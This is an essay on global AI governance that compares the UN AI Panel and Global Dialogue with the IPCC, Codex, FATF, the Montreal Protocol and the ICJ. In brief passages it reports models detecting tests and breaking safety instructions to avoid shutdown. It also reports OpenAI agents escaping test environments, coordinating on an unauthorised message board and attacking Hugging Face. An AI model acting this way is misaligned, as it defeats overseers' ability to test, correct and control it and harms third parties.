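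In *Communication about authority and purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022) describe a conjoint experiment in the same two countries. They showed people invented options with randomly varied features to work out which features changed people's minds. People had less confidence in a body with extensive authority over its members, but information about its procedures and performance had larger effects. A designer might conclude that binding power reduces support somewhat, but that a good process and good results could probably win it back.

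The largest experiment on AI is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. Respondents also preferred governments to companies as regulators, and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each.

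The averages combine countries with different preferences, which matters for a global mechanism. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference, so support for international rules was weakest in the two countries that lead in AI. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves. The experiment tested "international" regulation in general, so it does not show whether people would accept a particular body with particular members and votes.

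An American survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), gives a somewhat different impression. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, respondents most often answered "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or one between government and business, even though most respondents thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. But people who trust a partnership to run AI systems may not want it to regulate American companies. The survey also had no randomized element, so it cannot show what caused people's answers.

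### Are good results enough?

In a 2022 article on political legitimacy in global AI governance, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that discussions of "good" governance too often consider only outcomes and overlook how people make the decisions. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, which means roughly that people who must live under the rules can take part in shaping them as equals. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short of that standard. Both September pledges would too, even if the evaluators did excellent work.

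Someone who takes the danger of extinction seriously may find this beside the point. LBC reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If he is anywhere near right, a few people in a position to reduce the danger now should surely do so, and consulting eight billion others might take too long. Extinction would also end everyone's chance of having a say.

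The usual reply is that people disagree about which results are good. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people differ on how likely it is and what they would give up to reduce the risk. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slower progress could mean more deaths like that one, and a seriously ill person might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse. Lundgren and Tallberg found a strong preference for safety over innovation in Britain, Germany and the United States, but only a modest one in India and no statistically significant one in China. Amodei also wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and few people in Beijing would count that as a good result.

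The argument from extinction seems strong enough to justify acting before any consultation, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the decisions with the same people afterwards. Firefighters can break down a door without holding a vote, but they act under laws that other people made, and someone can hold them to account the next day. A developer that judges the danger, chooses the remedy and profits from the product has no such checks unless somebody creates them.

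A bad process can also prevent the good result. Landemore and Tang argue that developers and governments would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. A company that engages its own evaluators and sets the thresholds they apply cannot give a rival company that confidence, let alone a rival government. If avoiding extinction depends on several competitors holding back together, each will need to trust whoever checks the others.

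## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue: what they may do and what they have done

Rival developers and governments have no outside checker they all trust. The UN AI Panel is an obvious candidate because it is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI science regularly, and because no government voted against creating it. The UN General Assembly set it up together with the AI Dialogue, a yearly meeting open to every member state. The Panel has now published a preliminary report and the Dialogue has met once, so what they have done can be compared with what their rules allow.

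### What resolution 79/325 allows

UN members promised both bodies in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, sets out the details. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. Some accounts name the United States as its sponsor, apparently confusing it with resolution 78/265, an American proposal that the Assembly adopted in March 2024 and that resolution 79/325 cites in its opening lines.

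Neither body may address military AI. They can discuss how criminals might use a model to attack a hospital, but not how an army might use it to choose targets. This excludes some of the decisions outsiders have most reason to worry about, though the military powers would probably not have accepted the resolution otherwise.

The Panel's main job is to publish a yearly report that summarizes existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it may report that a safeguard fails half the time, but it may not tell governments to ban the models that rely on it. It can also publish briefs on single subjects when it sees a need, which partly makes up for the slow yearly cycle. However, it has no right to information. Members may consult outside experts informally, but a developer can decline to talk to members.

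The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications, considers names that governments put forward and recommends a list to the Assembly, which appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. People who work for AI companies may join, but every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Governments have no part in approving the Panel's reports, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. But the Panel's co-chairs meet the Assembly up to twice a year to describe their work and hear governments' views.

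The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and takes place alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. If all 193 member states spoke for three minutes each, their speeches alone would take nearly ten hours. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

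The Assembly listed seven areas for discussion, including safe AI systems, human rights, and help for countries that lack computing power and skills. The stated aim is to have AI serve the UN's development goals and to close the digital divides between and within countries. Restraining frontier developers is not part of that aim, although a delegate could still raise it.

The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support both bodies from the UN's existing resources. The Assembly also encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be disclosed publicly. A frontier developer could therefore help pay for the Panel that assesses its products. This would be a conflict of interest even though outsiders could see the contribution.

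The Assembly may decide whether both bodies continue, and on what terms, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

### What changed between drafts

Earlier versions would have given both bodies somewhat more to do. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) collected ideas from consultations with governments in January and February that year. By July negotiators had a fourth revised draft, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, which was close to the final wording but differed in a few important places.

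| Subject | February 2025 paper | July 2025 draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel's work | Regular assessments, "early warnings" about fast-moving technology, and new research on gaps in countries' capacity | One yearly summary of existing research, plus briefs | Same as July |
| Choosing members | Open nominations, overseen by a selection committee | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints, with at most two members from one employer | Same as July, plus nominations from governments and at most two members of one nationality |
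| Support | A secretariat within the UN | Help from existing UN resources | Same as July |
| What governments produce together | Non-binding outputs | A negotiated declaration, which companies and others could endorse | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

The early warnings had already been dropped by July. Governments can more easily accept a summary of published research because it covers what others have already said in public, but it will usually arrive too late to serve as a warning.

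Governments gained some influence over the panel's membership in the last weeks of negotiation. Their nominations could bring in loyal candidates as well as qualified ones. The nationality limit probably helps most countries, because a list based on technical reputation alone could easily have been half American and Chinese.

Replacing the declaration was probably the most important change. The declaration would not have bound anyone, but governments would have had to agree on every line, and critics could have held any developer that endorsed it to its terms. "Common understandings" is loose enough to describe a two-page list of topics. The Dialogue did gain something from the rewrite, because the final text gives the job to the co-chairs of its 2027 session, while the July draft gave it to the diplomats running the wider review of the Compact.

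### The vote on the members

The agreement of August 2025 lasted less than six months. More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 places, and in February 2026 the Secretary-General submitted his list of nominees to the General Assembly. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies all voted in favour. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

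The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that she wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

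This description of the Panel is wrong, because a body that may not even make recommendations cannot dictate or regulate anything. It is more reasonable to worry that the Panel could gain such powers later, since international bodies sometimes do and many of the Panel's supporters would like it to.

The vote also showed that a majority of states can appoint a panel over the objections of the United States, where most frontier developers are based, but cannot give its members access to American laboratories.

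Two Americans nevertheless have seats: Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a linguist retired from the University of Colorado. China and Germany also have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. The table below groups the members listed in the United Nations report by region and compares the totals with a split based only on population.

| Region | Members | Seats if shared by population |
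|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia and Türkiye | 13 | 4 |
| Rest of Asia | 11 | 23 |
| Africa | 8 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 2 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 |

Europe has more seats on the Panel than Asia, which has more than five times as many people. African countries' share of the seats almost exactly matches their share of the world's population, which is rare among international bodies on technology. The imbalance is less troubling because members serve as individuals and don't vote on behalf of their countries, but where they come from still affects what they notice. In its report, the Panel notes that an AI scam in East Africa might run through mobile-money services in local languages, and that safeguards designed elsewhere could easily miss it.

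### What the Panel reported

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety (UN, 2026). In each area, governments need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. For instance, the clearest evidence that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus would be an outbreak.

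Much of the report is about how little anyone can learn from testing. The companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests. The United Nations panel adds that models may be able to detect when they are being tested, and that in laboratory settings some have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. The panel suggests more monitoring after release, deeper access for trusted evaluators, and tests that resemble real work.

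Its findings on jobs and services mostly show how much AI's effects depend on the country. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved many from blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat them. More than 1,000 languages now have enough speakers online and enough data for AI systems to include them properly, but developers build and test for only a small fraction of them.

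The Panel also distinguishes access to AI from influence over it. A country can rent an excellent foreign model and still have no control over its standards or safeguards. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The Panel summarizes existing research, so specialists will find little that is new. The Panel admits that this research comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. Its summary is more useful to, say, a ministry in Togo that has no AI scientists of its own and would rather not rely on an American company's account of American products.

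The report keeps fairly closely to its non-prescriptive mandate. It suggests that national AI safety institutes "may help", and it reflects a broad consensus, though no member is committed to every point. The co-chairs were blunter when speaking for themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said the risks to societies and to the human species were too high. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said the report had made the world's unequal position "impossible to set aside". Governments are legally free to disregard the report, which carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the UN.

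The Panel's briefs may prove more useful than its yearly report. In September it published one on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents had carried out in July after breaking out of their test environments and coordinating through an unauthorised message board. The brief appeared just as the General Assembly opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months is quick for the UN, and governments had the account in time for their busiest week of meetings. But the brief came after the attack, so the Panel has not yet given early warning in the sense the February 2025 paper meant.

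### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary lists more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Another account gives 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. By either count, far more governments took part than in the seven initiatives of 2019 to 2024 from which 118 states were absent.

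The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months collecting opinions and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with things like skills and computing power) first. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported that most other groups put safety first.

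This suggests that a mechanism run by governments would have different priorities from one that also included other groups. A health minister who lacks the computers to run a model has an understandable reason to ask for them, while someone outside government may be more worried about what the model could do. It doesn't show that the world's public disagrees with its governments, because people who choose to write to the UN are not a random sample.

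On 8 September the co-chairs published an 18-page summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity and not just access.
- Lasting gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
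- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

Safety, which most non-government groups had ranked first, has no area of its own. It was part of one of the meeting's four themes, so delegates may have discussed it and failed to agree. But the list is much closer to what governments asked for than to what the other groups wanted, and it is hard to imagine a government objecting to anything on it.

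Delegations agreed less on human rights than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Neither did Japan or Türkiye.

Silence in one speech is weak evidence of opposition, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, a human rights treaty. Still, a group that large drafts its statements carefully, and its members evidently cared more about other things. EJIL: Talk! identified access to the technology and the ability to set conditions on it as a recurring subject that might lead to real commitments.

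Civil society groups welcomed the meeting but criticized how it was run. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions wrote that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part and that other participants had few chances to engage governments directly. They asked for help with visas, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for people who could not travel or did not get to speak. The Global Network Initiative also reported a broader criticism from participants at a side event in Geneva, who said that international talks on AI do not show how outside contributions affect the outcome and give affected communities symbolic inclusion instead of real influence.

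That seems right, and the process seems fairly easy to improve. The co-chairs could publish a table of the main requests in the submissions and say which ones they took up. For instance, the five coalitions wanted the summary to name uses of AI that governments should prohibit, such as social scoring that harms people, but none of the four areas of agreement mentions a prohibition.

Governments also had less influence over the outcome than the UN's publicity implied. The UN announced that developing countries would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes", but the only formal outcome was a summary that two ambassadors wrote. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate the text, which reduces its political weight. A country that dislikes a sentence can say it never agreed to it.

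The Geneva meeting could have aimed higher. In January the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six results for the first two sessions, including a shared framework for evaluating frontier models, and warned against two days of scripted national statements. The meeting produced none of the six, and the governments' speeches ran over into the second day.

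One practical result was an improved online directory of the UN's own AI work, launched by three UN agencies. The agencies' figures, given in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, show that this work is scattered, with only 87 of 623 initiatives involving more than one UN body.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

A separate body with a similar name, the AI for Good Global Commission, met in Geneva in the same week. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, launched it at the start of July 2026. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce. According to IT-Online's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), the commission aims to strengthen trust in AI, widen access to it and apply it to practical problems. It will meet once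 a year at the ITU's AI summit.

The Commission has 44 members, eight of them African according to *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026). *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (InfoCom, 2026) lists the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, ministers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, and several heads of UN bodies. It also lists executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

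The launch announcement describes the members as political leaders, company executives and heads of UN agencies. It does not mention civil society groups, trade unions or independent scientists, so the people who sent the most submissions to the Dialogue have no category of their own. InfoCom names no American or Chinese officials among the politicians, though it does name companies from both countries.

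However, two frontier developers have seats on the Commission, and a minister from Togo can question their executives directly. That could be worth more to a small country than a three-minute speech. But the Commission can only suggest priorities and invite voluntary commitments, and people who want to influence it have to be on good terms with the ITU. Anyone judging a claim that "the UN's AI body" supports something should check which body is meant.

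### The road to New York, and the call from Bridgetown

The Dialogue's next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have a harder job than their predecessors because they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These go to the review of the Global Digital Compact in September.

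They start from a summary in which their predecessors admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), also from the center, points out that including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. It gives child protection, which came up repeatedly in Geneva, as an example of a promising subject.

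American opposition has not softened. On 23 September the Security Council, with France presiding, held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But around the same time, the United States made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It therefore seems to object more to giving everybody a say than to making agreements on AI.

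António Guterres has asked for much more than common understandings. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, he called on member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (quoted in Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society took part in the summit, according to Tan (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

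The UN chief suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he also wanted governments to use common terms, make their assessments of AI systems comparable and share lessons from serious incidents. A country that cannot test a frontier model itself could then use another country's results.

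The summit's formal outcome was more modest, a Call to Action that urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips and supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

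A year is very little time for this. Governments took eleven months to get from the Compact to resolution 79/325, which created two bodies that can only issue reports and hold discussions. The United States also objects to independent oversight. Guterres told reporters in Bridgetown that AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", but he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted. The deadline does not bind governments, and his successor may not treat it as binding either.

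### Where the two bodies stand on the authority scale

The Panel and the Dialogue are both at the lowest grade, "heard". The Panel has better access to governments than most advisers, with a guaranteed place at each Dialogue and up to two meetings a year with the Assembly. But no government, UN agency or developer has to reply to its findings. At the Dialogue, governments mostly hear from one another, and anyone can listen.

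The Dialogue could gain influence in 2027. If the Assembly builds its review around the common understandings, the Dialogue will in practice have set the agenda on AI. But the resolution calls the understandings only "an input", so the Assembly could equally well discuss other subjects instead. A short list of specific subjects, such as incident reporting, would be harder to ignore than a page of principles, but also harder to agree on.

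Several clauses could change either body's position:

| Paragraph | Current rule | What could raise authority | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Panel's reports are non-prescriptive | Permission to make recommendations, with a duty on someone to answer them | Pressure on members to avoid awkward subjects |
| 3 | The Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | Members whom all sides respect | Governments pressing for loyal candidates when terms end in 2029 |
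| 8 | Co-chairs consult governments on common understandings | A specific text that the 2027 review takes up | A vague text, or none |
| 9 | The Assembly encourages UN bodies to consider the Panel's and Dialogue's work | A duty to reply in public | Continued silence |
| 10 and 11 | Existing resources and voluntary gifts | A secure budget | Dependence on a few donors |
| 12 | The Assembly may decide on continuation in its 2027–28 session | A longer and wider mandate | A narrower mandate, or closure |

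Paragraph 9 is probably the easiest to improve. The Assembly has authority over the UN's own funds and programmes, so it could require them to explain within six months what they have done about each of the Panel's main findings. That would raise the Panel to "must be answered", at least inside the UN. Permission to make recommendations would not raise the Panel's status without a duty to answer them, and it would give the United States a better argument against renewal.

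The Assembly cannot put a similar duty on frontier developers, but a government with authority over them could. The EU, for example, could require any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to respond publicly to the Panel's findings about that kind of model. The company could disagree, but it would have to give its reasons, and people in countries with much smaller markets could read them too.

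## How advisory international bodies come to influence governments

Many international bodies can only give advice, yet some have led governments to change laws or close factories. Their advice usually gained force from something outside the bodies themselves, such as a trade treaty, nervous banks or a court. Designers who can't get a new body any real power can therefore ask what else might make its advice hard to ignore.

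### Governments approve the climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarizes climate research without recommending policies, much as the UN AI Panel does for AI. The big difference is that the IPCC's members are 195 governments. Scientists write its reports, and experts and governments comment on the drafts in three rounds, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Delegates then review the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the scientists present, until they agree on all of it.

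The IPCC (2024) calls this "approval". Governments "accept" the much longer report behind the summary as a whole, without discussing each line. The scientists can resist a change that contradicts the long report, but they can't make governments keep a sentence. In 2014 governments cut charts from a summary because the charts grouped emissions by countries' income. The material stayed in the longer documents, which far fewer ministers read.

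The 2023 summary shows both effects of approval. Delegates met in Switzerland that March and argued over the text for a week. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* reported that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary's message. But the approved text still said that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions by about 60% between 2019 and 2035. When the same governments met for climate talks in Dubai that December, they could hardly dispute a figure their own delegates had approved. Their joint decision repeated it and called for a transition away from fossil fuels.

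*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes this as governments gaining "ownership" of the findings. Ownership doesn't guarantee that governments will act, and global emissions rose again in 2023.

The procedure also favours governments with large, expert delegations. The book chapter *politics of approval* notes that governments often receive the final draft a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Poorer countries still fight over the wording. *Controversy over “losses and damages” and solar radiation modification* (Bomzan, 2022) reports that they argued with richer countries in 2022 about the phrase "losses and damages". Its place in an approved summary matters to poorer countries because they use almost the same phrase when they ask for money to cover climate harm.

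### A trade treaty gives food standards legal weight

Two UN agencies set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the 1960s to write international food standards, such as how much pesticide may remain on an apple. Governments were free to ignore these standards. Under an agreement on food safety measures that took effect in January 1995, the WTO presumes that a country's food rules are legal if they match the Codex standards. A country can set stricter rules only if a scientific risk assessment supports them. The standards are still voluntary, but a government that ignores them can lose a trade dispute.

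In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission had to decide on residue limits for five growth hormones used in cattle. The European Union banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, while the United States wanted to sell it. The Codex record shows that Spain, speaking for the EU, proposed postponing the decision and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Commission's observer complained that the secrecy contradicted a decision to make Codex more transparent, and warned that the European Community might rethink its participation. Several EU members distanced themselves from the warning.

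The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO the next year. In 1997 a dispute panel ruled that Europe had to adopt the international standard or prove an identifiable risk to health, according to Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*. The WTO's appeals body also ruled against the ban in January 1998, according to IATP's *The WTO Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*. But the appeals body rejected the panel's view that national rules must normally conform to Codex. Europe lost because its studies did not assess the specific risk from hormone residues in meat.

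Europe kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against about $117 million of European exports a year, which the EU could easily afford. A small country that depended on one export might well have dropped its rule.

Legal weight also made Codex votes more contested. In 2012 the Commission adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called this a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada. If a treaty gave the UN AI Panel's findings similar weight, governments would probably fight much harder over its members and the wording of its findings than they did in February 2026.

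### Banks act on the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from other countries and organisations check whether a state's laws meet the recommendations and work in practice. The FATF's grey list names states that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them. States that do not cooperate risk being put on the harsher blacklist, which now contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

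The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list on 25 October 2024, and the country agreed to an action plan. Côte d'Ivoire improved its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who really owns a company, and prosecuted more money launderers. In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete and decided to send inspectors. It removed the country from the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

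The FATF cannot fine a country, and it does not ask banks to apply extra checks to the countries on its *grey list* (2026). Banks often apply them anyway, because their own regulators could fine them for a mistake. Some stop serving customers in those countries.

Estimates of the resulting damage vary widely. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP across 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) put the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For an economy that produces $20 billion a quarter, roughly the size of Côte d'Ivoire's, that is $260–520 million. They also found that only 40–70% of the lost flow comes back after a country leaves the list.

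The two estimates partly measure different things. A country about to be listed already has weak controls, and investors may leave during the evaluation, before the list is published. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of publication. Other researchers have found no significant link between listing and several kinds of financial flow, perhaps because banks rely more on private reports about individual customers than on lists of countries. So the effect is probably real but smaller than the FATF's reputation suggests.

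A government may reform because it fears the consequences of being on the FATF's list, whether or not that fear is accurate. Morse (2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. Changing practice seems harder than changing law. The FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

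### The ozone treaty asks scientists before it decides

The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the century. It also required governments to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels before each review.

The first panels reported in 1989. Atmospheric scientists found that halving CFC use would not be enough to close the ozone hole over Antarctica. Engineers and economists found that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992, after another round of reports, they moved the deadline up to 1996.

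The panels could not set limits, but they reported to decision-makers shortly before a decision was due, and the protocol let governments tighten limits by vote without negotiating a new treaty. Ministers were likely to ask whether the problem was getting worse and whether anyone could fix it at an acceptable cost, and the panels answered both questions.

Some of the engineers worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. This was a conflict of interest, but it made the findings more persuasive, because a manufacturer could not easily claim that a substitute was impossible after a competitor's engineer had explained how to use it. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also expected to sell the replacements. A frontier AI developer that slowed down would have no replacement product to sell, so expert advice alone would probably influence it less.

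### Courts take up the climate opinion

About six years before the UN's latest vote on climate change, law students at the University of the South Pacific persuaded Vanuatu's government to seek a ruling on the issue from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), according to Grist's *In a rare show of global unity, countries adopt landmark climate ruling*. Vanuatu has roughly 330,000 people and cannot pressure a large emitter. It gathered support in the UN General Assembly, which in 2023 asked the court what states must do to protect the climate and what the consequences are if they fail.

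The court answered on 23 July 2025 with a unanimous advisory opinion. The opinion is not itself binding, but in it the court found that states have binding duties to prevent serious harm to the climate, and that a breach could lead to claims for compensation. These duties extend to regulating private companies, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025).

The IPCC supplied much of the scientific basis for the ICJ's climate ruling (Daily Maverick, *ICJ ruling a game changer that can potentially turbocharge climate action*, 2025). Governments that had approved the IPCC's summaries were poorly placed to dispute that science in court.

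National judges soon began to use the opinion. In September 2025 Canada's Federal Court cited it in holding that a court could decide a case brought by two houses, or traditional groups, of the Wet'suwet'en, an Indigenous people. The judge thought their claim might rest partly on international law, according to IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court*. Pindham and Bradeen also trace the opinion's influence in Dutch and French rulings. Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) describes this speed as surprising, especially in countries like Canada, where international law does not automatically become domestic law.

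The UN General Assembly endorsed the International Court of Justice (ICJ) opinion on climate change on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. It asked for a report in 2027 on how to improve compliance, and it put the subject on its agenda for 2028, according to IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026). The United States voted against the resolution, having told its embassies in February that it strongly opposed it. Nearly two-thirds of the world's climate lawsuits are in American courts, which have never been sure how much weight to give ICJ opinions, according to The Star's *Analysis-World Court climate opinion turns up the legal heat on governments* (2025).

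It is too early to say whether any country will emit less because of the opinion. Small states can take more encouragement from Britain's talks on returning the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, which followed an earlier ICJ opinion, in 2019. The Star cites those talks as an example of a government respecting the court.

The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice what a state owes other states when a company on its territory releases an AI system that causes harm abroad. No state could veto the request. The answer would probably be vaguer than the court's 2025 opinion on climate change, because the court had several climate treaties to interpret and there are far fewer on AI. It would also be slow, since the climate opinion came more than two years after the Assembly requested it.

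### A pandemic warning that changed little

The World Health Organization and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to check whether the world was ready for a health emergency. Its members included senior scientists and former political leaders. In September 2019 it warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and asked governments to take seven kinds of action. COVID-19 appeared about three months later. In 2020 the board reported little progress on any of the seven.

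Nothing suggests that governments were about to act on the board's warning, although three months would have been too short a time to rebuild a health system anyway. The board had expertise and its warning was accurate, but governments had not approved the warning, no treaty referred to it, and no meeting had to decide anything because of it. A finance minister faced no penalty for spending nothing on preparation, but would have had to justify spending a billion on masks.

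This is an uncomfortable precedent for the UN AI Panel, which also has respected members and warns of harms that may not have happened yet.

### Why some advice works

Barnett and Finnemore, in *Rules for the World* (2004), argue that international bodies have authority of their own, beyond the powers governments lend them. People defer to a body because governments gave it a task, because it has expertise, or because it seems to serve a shared moral purpose. A body can also shape how others see a problem. Once the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) classifies a country as deficient, for example, a bank officer who has never been there treats it as a risk.

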